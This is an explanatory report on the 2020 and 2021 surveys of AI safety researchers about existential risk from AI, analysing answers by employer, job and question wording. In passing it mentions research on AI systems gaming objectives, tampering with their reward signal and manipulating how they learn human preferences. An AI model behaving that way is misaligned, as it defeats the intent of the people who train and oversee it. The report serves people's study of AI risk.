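# Surveys of AI safety researchers broken down by employer: the 2020 and 2021 polls and what followed

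## The organisations, the two polls and the terms they use

In August 2020 and May 2021, researchers polled people who work on AI safety and AI governance about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. AI safety is the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. AI governance is the study of the policies and institutions around them.

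The polls show how much people in this small field disagreed, what sort of disaster they had in mind and, for 2021, how their answers varied by employer. They show very little about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The 2020 poll did not go to DeepMind or OpenAI, and nobody in 2021 named DeepMind as an employer, so the only evidence on such companies comes from the few people who named OpenAI in May 2021.

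Clarke, apc (the forum name of Alexis Carlier) and Schuett reported the 2020 poll in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They mainly wanted to know how a catastrophe would come about. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the 2021 poll and asked only two questions, one about losses from too little technical safety research and one about losses from AI systems that do not do what their deployers intended. He included an optional box for the respondent's affiliation and published the affiliations beside the answers, so readers can compare employers. Respondents in 2020 could also name an employer, but Clarke and his co-authors published a shortened version of their results with no breakdown by organisation.

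### Who employed the respondents

A lab, in what follows, is a company that builds the most capable AI systems. In these polls that means OpenAI and DeepMind.

OpenAI, in San Francisco, was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2020 it had set up a for-profit arm in which Microsoft was investing a billion dollars, so its staff belong with the labs. That year it released GPT-3, a language model that could learn a new task from a few examples, and its safety staff worked closely with models of this kind. In one project, people judged summaries, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and the team trained the summarising model to score well on those predictions. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano worked on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer to a question they could not answer unaided.

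DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, belonged to Google. Its safety team collected cases of AI systems that satisfied the letter of an objective but not its intent. The team also looked for ways to penalise a system for closing off options that people might want later, and to keep it from tampering with its own reward signal. Neither poll identifies any responses as theirs. Bensinger sent his questions to DeepMind through a contact there and assigned the company brown in the chart legend of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, the post in which he invited readers to guess the results, but he had no points to plot in that colour.

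The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an academic centre (a university research group on AI risk). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to bring philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists together on large questions about humanity's future. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Allan Dafoe set up its Governance of AI Program in 2017, and this later became FHI's largest team. An FHI respondent might therefore be a mathematician studying how an AI system could manipulate the process by which it learns what people want, or a lawyer drafting a promise for AI firms to share extreme profits with humanity.

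FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, but it was in trouble by the time of the polls. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The governance programme left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. This blurs the line between academic and nonprofit staff in Bensinger's poll, which asked people for their employer that same year. FHI shut on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

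The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. It is also an academic centre, but it focused much more on machine learning. Much of its work was on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching what they do. CHAI researchers also worked out how this inference goes wrong. For example, if the system believes that someone turned down an option that was never available, it will conclude that they did not want it.

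The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is also in Berkeley but has no tie to the university. It is a nonprofit, which in this report means an independent charity or funder. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares led it at the time of the polls. Its researchers did mostly mathematical and conceptual work and by default did not publish it. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described the main project, which began in 2017, as a search for a new foundation for AI that people could align with human aims. The foundation was not to rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains nearly all modern systems. He wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI's public work that year was about the theory of agency. It included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as something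 the observer draws, while other theories take the boundary as given.

MIRI's leaders added that they remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anybody else. They published this in December 2020, less than five months before Bensinger's questions reached their research team, so it matters for interpreting MIRI's answers to the 2021 poll. The leaders' view can't be assumed to be everyone's at MIRI, though. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, spent part of 2020 comparing eleven leading proposals for building safe advanced AI from ordinary machine learning. The leaders' view has since hardened. In a footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that humanity should not attempt technical alignment with its present cognitive ability.

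Open Philanthropy was a nonprofit funder. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). From 2015 on, its main role in AI safety was deciding whose research to fund. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said that its mission had not changed (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

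These employers were linked by funding and by people. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, about two thirds of the support MIRI reported for the year. Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy FHI's most important funder, with one grant of £13.3 million in 2018. Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI. Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at FHI and a research associate of MIRI, and in 2020 he published with three people from DeepMind.

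A declared affiliation is the employer a respondent chose to name, and it reduces all of this to a word or two. A blank answer is also ambiguous, because Bensinger's "no affiliation specified" group includes both people who had no employer in the field and people who preferred not to say.

### What the numbers mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A government using AI to crush dissent so thoroughly that nobody could ever overthrow it could count as one, even if humanity survived. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild everything.

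A catastrophe estimate is the probability that a respondent gives to an existential catastrophe from AI. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. An estimate of 10% means that the respondent finds the event about as likely as drawing one particular ball at random from ten. Two well-informed people can give very different estimates without either making an arithmetical mistake.

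A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. For war and catastrophe:

P(war | catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through war) / P(catastrophe)

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios, or some other one, was to have caused it. For example, they asked for the probability of war, given a catastrophe. A scenario weighting is the way a respondent divides the probability among the scenarios.

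Scenario weightings are easy to misread. Take one researcher whose catastrophe estimate is 2% and who puts half of the weight on war, and a second whose estimate is 60% and who puts a tenth of the weight on war. The first has the heavier weighting for war by a factor of five. But multiply each weighting by the matching estimate, and the first researcher thinks a catastrophe through war has a 1% chance while the second thinks it has a 6% chance. A weighting says which dangers loom large relative to the others, and it is silent on whether the person is worried at all. (That is also the attraction of the method, because someone who thinks the whole risk is tiny can still answer.)

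The gap between the mean and the median can also mislead readers of both polls. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number. Suppose five people give catastrophe estimates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 98%. The table shows how the mean and median change if the most worried person gives a lower estimate or doesn't reply.

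| Invented answers (%) | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 98 | 27 | 10 |
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 13.4 | 10 |
| 2, 5, 10, 20 | 9.25 | 7.5 |

In the top row, one person's high answer pulls the mean above the other four answers, while the median would be the same whether that person had said 30% or 98%. Somebody who trusts all five equally and wants a single pooled probability has a reason to use the mean, but the median is better for finding out what a typical respondent thinks. Without that person's answer, the mean falls by about two thirds, so one person's decision not to respond can affect the mean more than anything the others wrote.

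Five is a realistic number, since five people named MIRI as their employer in the 2021 poll. Answers near 100% are also realistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the 2020 poll, gives a range of 0.1% to 100% for the individual estimates, with a median of about 10%.

### The order of events

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their poll in August 2020, and Bensinger ran his from 3 to 26 May 2021. Both polls took place after the release of GPT-3 and well over a year before the release of ChatGPT. Bensinger published his results first, on 1 June 2021, and Clarke and colleagues published theirs on 8 June, ten months after their poll. The people who answered Bensinger's poll therefore could not have adjusted their numbers to published results from the 2020 poll.

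Earlier polls had also asked about the dangers of AI. Sandberg credits FHI with pioneering systematic surveys of what expert communities expect from AI. These surveys grouped people by field or by the meeting they had attended. Attendees at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several kinds of experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at about 7%. The same post warns that people who found the subject silly may not have responded.

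A threefold gap between fields was a good reason to suspect that the result depends largely on who is surveyed. It could not show whether the employer matters, because technical researchers at companies and universities were grouped together.

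## How the May 2021 poll was run and what it asked

Bensinger decided to run the 2021 poll after an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had criticised an analysis for giving one class of AI disasters a low probability. He suspected that AI safety researchers' views differed so much between organisations that any average would depend on which ones a pollster included. The poll also let him check a prediction he had made in 2017 about how worried these researchers were.

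Bensinger originally planned to put one question to technical safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He added Open Philanthropy and included people who work on strategy and forecasting at the suggestion of Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind. He added a second question at the suggestion of Carl Shulman, who also commented on the drafts.

### Who received it

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He asked a representative at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass the poll to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them in the past.

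He put the number of recipients at about 117, a total based partly on estimates. CHAI's representative gave a figure from memory and thought it might be off by one or two. FHI's representative sent the poll to a fairly large group and guessed that five to eight of them didn't fit the description. Barnes posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fit. The total includes her guess at how many of them did.

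Forty-four of the 117 people replied (38%). Leaving out eight people at FHI whose inclusion is doubtful would only raise that to 40%. The OpenAI figure could be further off, and nobody can now distinguish people in the Slack channel who chose not to answer from those who thought the message was for others. Timing doesn't seem to have affected the response rate. Some people only received the poll on 17 May, nine days before it closed, but among respondents who named an employer, Bensinger found nearly the same response rate for late and early recipients.

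Respondents could fill in the affiliation box, leave comments and tick two other boxes, one for having done a lot of technical safety research and one for having done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis. Of the 44 respondents, 26 ticked only the technical box, 10 only the governance box, 2 both and 6 neither. Twenty-seven named an employer.

### The two questions

In Question 1, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable overall than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. In Question 2, he asked how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

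For Question 1, Bensinger wanted respondents to estimate the probability that our future will turn out drastically worse than that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety. In the notes, he suggested imagining that people could run copies of human brains as software, so that ten thousand top researchers could work together on technical safety for 200 subjective years (years as the researchers experience them) well before anybody built AGI, meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a person. This technology would somehow change nothing else about the world. He did not want respondents to compare our future with one in which God hands us a perfect program.

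He included both questions in case they got very different answers, and they often did. It's easiest to see why by splitting up the ways that things could go wrong. Call a loss "misalignment" if it happens because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended, and call any loss "fixable" if the 10,000 researchers would have prevented it. Then, roughly:

Question 1 = fixable misalignment + other fixable losses

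Question 2 = fixable misalignment + unfixable misalignment

Both answers include the probability of fixable misalignment, so they differ only because of the other losses each one counts. Someone's answer to Question 2 is higher than their answer to Question 1 if they think unfixable misalignment is more likely than the other fixable losses, and lower if they think it is less likely.

One respondent answered 20% to Question 1 and 90% to Question 2, which on this arithmetic implies a probability of at least 70% for unfixable misalignment. This fits their comment that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that humanity needed a major effort on a much broader range of things. Another respondent answered 73% and 70%, and explained that some AI dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions. Such dangers raise the answer to Question 1 but not to Question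 2.

Excluding one person who gave ranges, 29 respondents gave a lower answer to Question 1 than to Question 2, nine gave the same answer to both and five gave a higher answer to Question 1. The person who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap. Whoever builds the decisive AI system might apply the solution badly or not at all. Safe systems might always be less capable than unsafe ones, in which case competition would push people towards the unsafe ones. The problem might also have no solution.

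One respondent, who answered 10% and 5%, counted dangers such as nuclear war and climate change in Question 1, reasoning that a massive research effort might also fix humanity's failures to coordinate. That's a fair reading of Bensinger's notes, since he asked respondents to compare two worlds and did not say that AI had to cause the difference. So an answer to Question 1 isn't necessarily an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Question 2 is too narrow to provide one, because it leaves out disasters in which AI does exactly what its deployers want, such as a dictator using obedient AI systems to make his rule permanent.

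### Where Question 1 goes wrong

Respondents disagreed about what the extra research would include. One, who answered 68% and 63%, counted cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. Another, who answered 15% and 30%, imagined the researchers handing over a blueprint that the builders of AGI might ignore. This person wrote that if the researchers had built the system themselves, the first answer would have roughly doubled to match the second. A third, who answered 50% and 70%, set aside the ideal effort described in the notes and pictured alignment research going much better than it was.

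The instruction to hold everything else fixed is a bigger problem. One respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, argued that a civilisation willing to stop and do all that research first would have to be willing to give up a lot of competitive advantage, and that this willingness alone would remove most of the risk. Another pointed out that a world making a tremendous effort on technical safety would surely put far more into governance and ethics too.

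Readers who tried the questions hit the same problem. Commenting on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, a reader called Michael reported that his answer to Question 1 was 2.5% before he read the note about the 10,000 researchers and 4% afterwards. He thought such a group would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and would drift into moral philosophy, political science and AI governance. Even if told to stick to technical work, he thought, they would do the other work anyway and make it look technical.

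I don't think there is a clean fix for this within two questions.

The thought experiment gave "not enough research" a standard for what counts as enough, but it also required respondents to make estimates about a world that many of them found hard to take seriously.

### The pooled answers

The mean answer was about 30% for Question 1 and 40% for Question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers ran from 1.9% to 98%. One respondent objected to giving a single number and answered 10–50% and 10–90%. The other 43 break down like this:

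| Answer | Question 1 (people) | Question 2 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 10–24% | 20 | 13 |
| 25–49% | 6 | 8 |
| 50–74% | 6 | 12 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 6 |

Only eight people answered Question 2 with a figure between 25% and 49%, the band that contains both the mean and the median. Thirteen were in the band below and 12 in the band above. Quoting "40%" as the group's opinion is therefore misleading, because most respondents would have considered it too high or too low.

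The precision of the answers is also doubtful. Ten people answered Question 1 with exactly 10%, which looks more like a round number for "unlikely but serious" than the result of a calculation. One respondent had spent about three minutes on the questions. Another gave answers to the nearest three percentage points, then admitted that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could change them by tens of points. A third said that people shouldn't take the numbers seriously. But one had been thinking about the questions for years, and noticed with some unease that their answers had barely changed in the last two.

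### How much is "drastically less"?

Bensinger avoided the term "existential risk" in the questions because he worried that people would confuse it with the risk of extinction, though the term appeared in the title, which every respondent could see. He used "drastically less" instead. That phrase has no defined threshold, and commenters discussed it below the published results.

A commenter asked whether Bensinger meant a relative or an absolute loss. If the future could contain billions of galaxies' worth of good lives, losing 0.1% of it would be an enormous absolute loss, but a future 99.9% as good as possible still sounds like a success. Bensinger answered that he meant a large relative loss. Losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly count, while losing one galaxy would not.

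That is a much lower bar than the usual definitions of existential risk set. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, compares the main ones. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and in 2012 he referred to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that potential. Toby Ord deliberately left the threshold vague in his book *The Precipice* (2020), but wrote that after an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The Convergence Analysis post favours the wording "the vast majority" and puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category.

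During the exchange Bensinger looked again at Bostrom's 2012 paper and concluded that its definition was closer to Ord's than to his own. He still preferred his own because he found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe. But he conceded that it was perhaps lucky he had left his nonstandard definition out of the poll, because respondents had probably answered with something closer to Ord's in mind.

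A respondent might think there is a 10% chance that AI destroys nearly everything of value and a further 20% chance that it leaves people in a pleasant world that is permanently half as good as it might have been. The same beliefs would give an answer of 10% under Ord's threshold and 30% under Bensinger's. At least one real respondent faced this problem. They answered 20% to both questions, called the phrase confusing, and said they had split the difference between a future that is great but could have been far better and one in which we destroy the world.

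Bensinger argued that the threshold rarely matters. If AGI failures almost always destroy 98% or more of the future's value, as he thought many scenarios would, a threshold of 50% works as well as one of 80%. This is a good argument for people who share his view of how AI goes wrong, but a weaker one for a poll meant to find out whether respondents share it. He agreed that he might put a number in the question if he ran the poll again. The commenter suggested asking about several thresholds between 1% and 99%, or asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to lose.

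Bensinger's wording differs from the textbook definitions in more than its missing percentage. Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by lost potential, while Bensinger asked about lost value. These are different because humanity could keep all its options open and then use them badly. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines whether a definition should use potential or expected value, and whether to judge a catastrophe beforehand, from the probabilities, or afterwards, from what happened.

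### What did the deployers intend?

Question 2 depends on the words "wanted/intended", and several respondents wrote down how much their answer would change on another reading:

- One answered 50%, but noticed that this covered futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since AI that is too weak to help also fails to do what people want. On the most plausible narrow reading, this person's answer was more like 15%.
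- One answered 56%, taking the question to be about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future. Read literally, it would also cover AI systems that disobey deployers with bad intentions, which might be an improvement. The literal answer was 38%.
- One answered 96% and expected that deployers might simply not care what happened. This person still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, on the grounds that the deployers would have expected something else in the back of their minds. Without that assumption the answer was 85%.

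Using these three lower figures reduces the mean for Question 2 from 40.1% to 38.6% and leaves the median at 30%. The readings that respondents reported therefore have little effect on the pooled result, though they change the individual answers a lot. The other respondents may have read the question in just as many ways without mentioning it.

Some objections were about more than wording. A respondent from MIRI asked whether "wanted" refers to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection. Another, from Open Philanthropy, had included in their answer the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent to give an AI system anything definite to get right, so it could only shape our preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. It is hard to say whether that would be a failure of AI or a fact about people, and this respondent wasn't sure it was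 a central example of a drastic loss.

### Quoting the results

Bensinger published the answers without any planned analysis and advised against drawing strong conclusions. The answers were individuals' views, not their organisations' positions. People's opinions could have affected whether they replied, and the averages left out all the caveats. He added that respondents who had followed the forum argument might have anchored on it, or been influenced by knowing that he, a MIRI employee, thought the risk was high. He also noticed that people with high estimates left more substantive comments, so the comments, including the ones above, may not represent the field.

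Shah, who had helped design the poll, was blunter. Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of his AI alignment newsletter written in his own name and not DeepMind's, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and full of selection biases. He told readers not to link to the poll with the words "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". He was also wary of taking the figures too seriously because respondents to the 2020 poll had disagreed about which scenarios were likely.

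PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, listed the poll's mean estimate alongside estimates from Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. It attributed the mean to "44 AI safety researchers", but only 28 of the 44 had ticked the box for technical safety research.

Bensinger also dropped most of his caveats in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023), where he wrote that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given double-digit probabilities in answer to Question 2. The 91% is 40 of the 44 people who replied. The list included DeepMind, which no respondent had named, and left out FHI, which ten had named. About 73 recipients never replied. If all of them would have given less than 10%, the true share is 34%, and if all of them would have given 10% or more, it is 97%. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range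 requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

One commenter on that post compared the claim to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, as evidence that most philosophers do. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the group as representative of AI experts in general, but it is a little unfair to the original poll, because Bensinger had set out to learn what this particular group thought.

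## The 2021 answers, organisation by organisation

Of the 27 people who named an employer in the 2021 poll, ten worked at FHI, six at OpenAI, five at MIRI, four at Open Philanthropy and two at CHAI or elsewhere at UC Berkeley. Another 17 didn't name one. Bensinger released every answer with the names removed. In a comment below *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, he gave the mean for each organisation, which match the means calculated from the individual answers. Most of the medians in the table and most other figures in this section are new calculations from the same answers.

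| Declared affiliation | People | Question 1 mean (%) | Question 1 median (%) | Question 2 mean (%) | Question 2 median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 13 | 12.5 | 21 | 26 |
| FHI | 10 | 19 | 10 | 27 | 15 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16 | 17.5 | 35 | 42.5 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| MIRI | 5 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| DeepMind | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| None given | 17 | 33 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
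| Everyone | 44 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Question 1 was about losses from too little technical safety research, and Question 2 was about losses from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. The last two rows exclude the one person who answered with ranges.

OpenAI's staff were the least worried and MIRI's the most worried on both questions, judging by mean answers. MIRI's staff also had the highest medians, but FHI's medians were lower than OpenAI's on both questions. On Question 2, the median was about 15% at FHI and about 26% at OpenAI.

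The groups are small enough to print every answer, which makes it easier to see why the two averages differ. Each column is sorted from lowest to highest, so numbers in the same position don't necessarily come from the same person.

| Declared affiliation | Question 1 answers (%) | Question 2 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 2, 10, 22, 30, 30, 30 |
| FHI | 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 48, 50 | 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 40, 50, 50, 56 |
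| Open Philanthropy | 5, 15, 20, 25 | 6, 35, 50, 50 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 10, 68 | 15, 63 |
| MIRI | 26, 50, 80, 96, 98 | 66, 70, 70, 96, 98 |
| None given | 3, 5, 10, 10, 10, 14, 20, 20, 20, 25, 30, 60, 60, 73, 80, 92 | 3, 5, 10, 18, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 92, 95 |

FHI's respondents split into two groups on Question 2. Six answered between 10% and 15%, four answered between 40% and 56%, and nobody was near the mean of 27%. Half of OpenAI's respondents answered exactly 30%, but two answers of 2% and 10% pulled the mean down to 21%. The person who answered 2% put the chance that humans build AGI at about 94%, but thought it would very probably go well. They added that they took even a probability that low seriously.

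The CHAI row represents only two people. Its 39% on Question 2 is the midpoint of their answers, 15% and 63%. The label was "CHAI or UC Berkeley", so they may not both have worked at CHAI.

Open Philanthropy's mean rises from 16% on the first question to 35% on the second, while no other organisation's rises by more than 10 points. One of its respondents, who answered 20% and 50%, explained that work on deployment seemed really important and that they didn't count it as technical research. A funder's staff might well think this way, since they have to consider everything that could prevent a disaster, but only four of them responded. One of the four hadn't worked on AI for about four years and called their answer off the cuff.

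### Putting the average back together

Bensinger published three figures for Question 2 that between them cover everybody: 80% for MIRI, 27.8% for people who named any other employer, and 44.6% for people who named none. Weighting each by the number of people behind it gives back the pooled mean:

(5 × 80 + 22 × 27.8 + 16 × 44.6) / 43 ≈ 40.1

The last group counts as 16 people and not 17 because of the respondent who gave ranges.

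MIRI's five answers make up 12% of the 43 answers and 23% of their sum. Without them, the mean falls from 40% to about 35%, and the median stays at 30%. On Question 1, the mean falls from 30% to 25% and the median from 20% to 15%.

The people who named no employer matter more, because there are three times as many of them and their mean on Question 2 is 17 points above that of people who named an employer other than MIRI. Five of them answered 70% or more, while none of the 22 people who named OpenAI, FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy answered above 63%.

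Some of the people who left their employer blank may be MIRI staff, as Bensinger pointed out. He sent the poll to 17 people at MIRI, and if they replied at the overall rate of 38%, six or seven of them did. Five named MIRI, which leaves roughly one or two among the blanks. Removing two people who each answered 80% would lower the mean of the remaining 14 to about 40%, still well above the 27.8% for the named non-MIRI group. MIRI staff among the blanks therefore can't explain the whole difference, unless they were much more likely than everyone else both to reply and to leave out their employer.

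Bensinger checked whether people at MIRI had replied at a higher rate. They made up about 15% of the recipients and about 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference of one person with numbers this small.

### Was OpenAI really lower?

The comparison that interests most readers is between the lab and everybody else, and the evidence for it is six answers.

OpenAI's mean on Question 2 is six points below FHI's. FHI's mean is 12 points below CHAI's. If "academic centre" were a meaningful category in this poll, you would expect the two academic centres to resemble each other more than either resembles a company, and on these means FHI is closer to OpenAI. (The CHAI figure is two people, so this is weak evidence too. It does show that "academics were more worried than lab staff" is a poor summary of the table.)

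Even the six-point gap between FHI and OpenAI on Question 2 depends on how two FHI respondents read the question. Both gave a lower figure for a different reading, one 15% instead of 50% and the other 38% instead of 56%. Using those figures lowers FHI's mean from 26.8% to 21.5%, against OpenAI's 20.7%. Nobody at OpenAI gave an alternative answer to Question 2. The respondent who would have doubled their Question 1 answer under another reading was at OpenAI, and the change would have raised its mean on that question from 13% to 15%.

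A fairer test compares OpenAI with everyone who named another employer. These 21 people had a mean of 42% on Question 2, 22 points above OpenAI's. Without the five from MIRI, the mean for the remaining 16 is 30% and the gap is ten points, so the MIRI respondents account for more than half of the original gap.

If six of the 22 non-MIRI answers to Question 2 were picked at random, their mean would be at least as low as that of OpenAI's six answers about one time in seven (10,902 of 74,613 possible selections). A result like this would therefore come up fairly often even if the employer made no difference. Including the five MIRI answers lowers the chance to about one in 26 (11,507 of 296,010).

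This calculation is only an illustration. It tests whether the affiliation labels matter among the people who replied, who were not a random sample of any group. It can't correct for OpenAI staff who ignored a message in a Slack channel, or for those who replied but left the affiliation box empty.

A calculation that uses all the organisations at once leads to the same conclusion. It measures the total variation by adding up the squared distance of each person's answer from the overall mean, then splits that total into differences between the organisations' means and disagreement within each organisation. For the 27 people who named an employer, 61% of the variation on Question 2 lies between organisations. Without MIRI the figure is 11%. Assigning the four remaining labels at random would produce 14% on average, so knowing whether a non-MIRI respondent worked at OpenAI, FHI, CHAI or Open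 Philanthropy was no more useful than knowing a random label. The corresponding figure for Question 1 is 19%, a little above chance.

That doesn't show that these four organisations had the same views. With only two to ten people in each group, the poll could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

Whatever the poll's other flaws, the 11 people who declared OpenAI or MIRI as their employer plainly disagreed about how dangerous AI is. On Question 2, every OpenAI answer was 30% or lower and every MIRI answer was 66% or higher. The groups barely avoided overlapping on Question 1, where the highest OpenAI answer was 25% and the lowest MIRI answer was 26%. If employers had been assigned to these 11 people at random, the chance of every MIRI answer being higher than every OpenAI answer would have been 1 in 462 for each question.

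### Technical researchers and governance researchers

The job differed as well as the employer, going by the research boxes that respondents ticked.

| Boxes ticked | People | Question 1 mean (%) | Question 1 median (%) | Question 2 mean (%) | Question 2 median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical only | 26 | 34 | 22.5 | 42 | 35 |
| Governance only | 10 | 19 | 12 | 32 | 16.5 |
| Neither | 6 | 22.5 | 20 | 37 | 28.5 |

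The remaining two people ticked both boxes. One was from MIRI and answered 98% and 96%, and the other was the person who gave ranges.

Technical researchers gave higher answers than governance researchers on every measure in the table. Four of the 26 technical researchers were from MIRI, and without them the technical means fall to 28% and 36%, which is only four points above the governance mean on Question 2. But the governance means also include an outlier, who named no employer and answered 80% and 95%. Without that person, they fall to 12% and 25%. The medians are more informative here. For technical researchers outside MIRI they are 20% and 30%, still clearly above the 12% and 16.5% for governance researchers.

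Governance researchers may have given low answers to Question 1 because it only counts losses that more technical research would have prevented. Three of the ten gave 50% for Question 2 and 20% or less for Question 1. Someone who expects AI to go badly because companies deploy it recklessly or governments fail to act will give a low answer to Question 1 however worried they are. People who choose to work on policy are probably more likely to expect this.

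Job and employer overlap heavily, so their effects are hard to separate. Of the seven governance researchers who named an employer, four were at FHI and three at Open Philanthropy. All five MIRI respondents had done technical work. At OpenAI, five of the six ticked the technical box and the sixth ticked nothing. Only FHI had several technical and several governance researchers. Its three technical researchers gave mean answers of 26% to Question 1 and 35% to Question 2, while its four governance researchers gave means of 11% and 22%. All four governance researchers answered Question 1 with 15% or less.

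FHI's general mean is therefore a bad yardstick for OpenAI's. Putting technical researchers at the lab beside technical researchers at the academic centres gives five people on each side:

| Technical researchers at | People | Question 1 mean (%) | Question 2 mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| FHI and CHAI/Berkeley | 5 | 31 | 37 |

On this comparison, the lab's respondents look a good deal less worried, by 20 points on Question 1 and 16 on Question 2. This is the best case in the 2021 data for a real difference between lab and academic staff, and a much better one than the headline comparison with FHI.

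The evidence still isn't strong. Of the 252 ways to split the ten answers into two groups of five, 24 give OpenAI a mean at least as low as the real one for Question 1, and 29 do for Question 2, so a random split would produce each result roughly one time in ten. The comparison was also chosen after looking at the data, and anyone who tries enough ways of dividing up 44 people will find a gap. If a new poll with 50 people on each side found the same 16-point gap, it would be hard to dismiss.

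People with the same job title may also have been worrying about different things. An FHI respondent who answered 50% to both questions, and who ticked neither box, said their research was designing practical systems that keep learning throughout their lives. They imagined a future in which AI becomes a cheap copy of a clever person with a narrow obsession, governments run many copies to speed up science, and the resulting technology ends scarcity. The dangers they listed were individuals misusing AI during the early phase, and humanity taking a "happiness drug" and settling for living like monks. Neither is clearly a case of an AI system failing to do what its deployers intended. This respondent gave one of the four high answers that lift FHI's mean above OpenAI's.

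### The people the table leaves out

No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Either no one at the company answered or those who did left the affiliation box blank, and the published answers don't show which. The people who left it blank include 12 who ticked only the technical box, and any of them could have worked there.

A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, who objected to how Bensinger used the poll, described it as a poll of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, perhaps because the post listed both companies among the organisations polled. But only six of the 44 respondents declared an affiliation with either company.

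Bensinger also wrote to people who had recently left OpenAI, but he gave them no category of their own in the results. Someone who had left in, say, January 2021 could have written "OpenAI", written the name of a new employer or left the box empty, so their answers could be in the OpenAI row, in another organisation's row or among the blanks. People who had just resigned could plausibly have had quite different views about the company's work from the colleagues who stayed.

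A group of OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei left the company around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which they announced publicly at the end of May 2021, within days of the poll's closing. Some of Anthropic's founders may have been among the people Bensinger wrote to, but he did not publish a list of recipients, and nobody wrote "Anthropic" in the affiliation box. If any of them answered, the poll includes some of the earliest views of Anthropic's staff on AI risk, but readers can't tell which answers are theirs.

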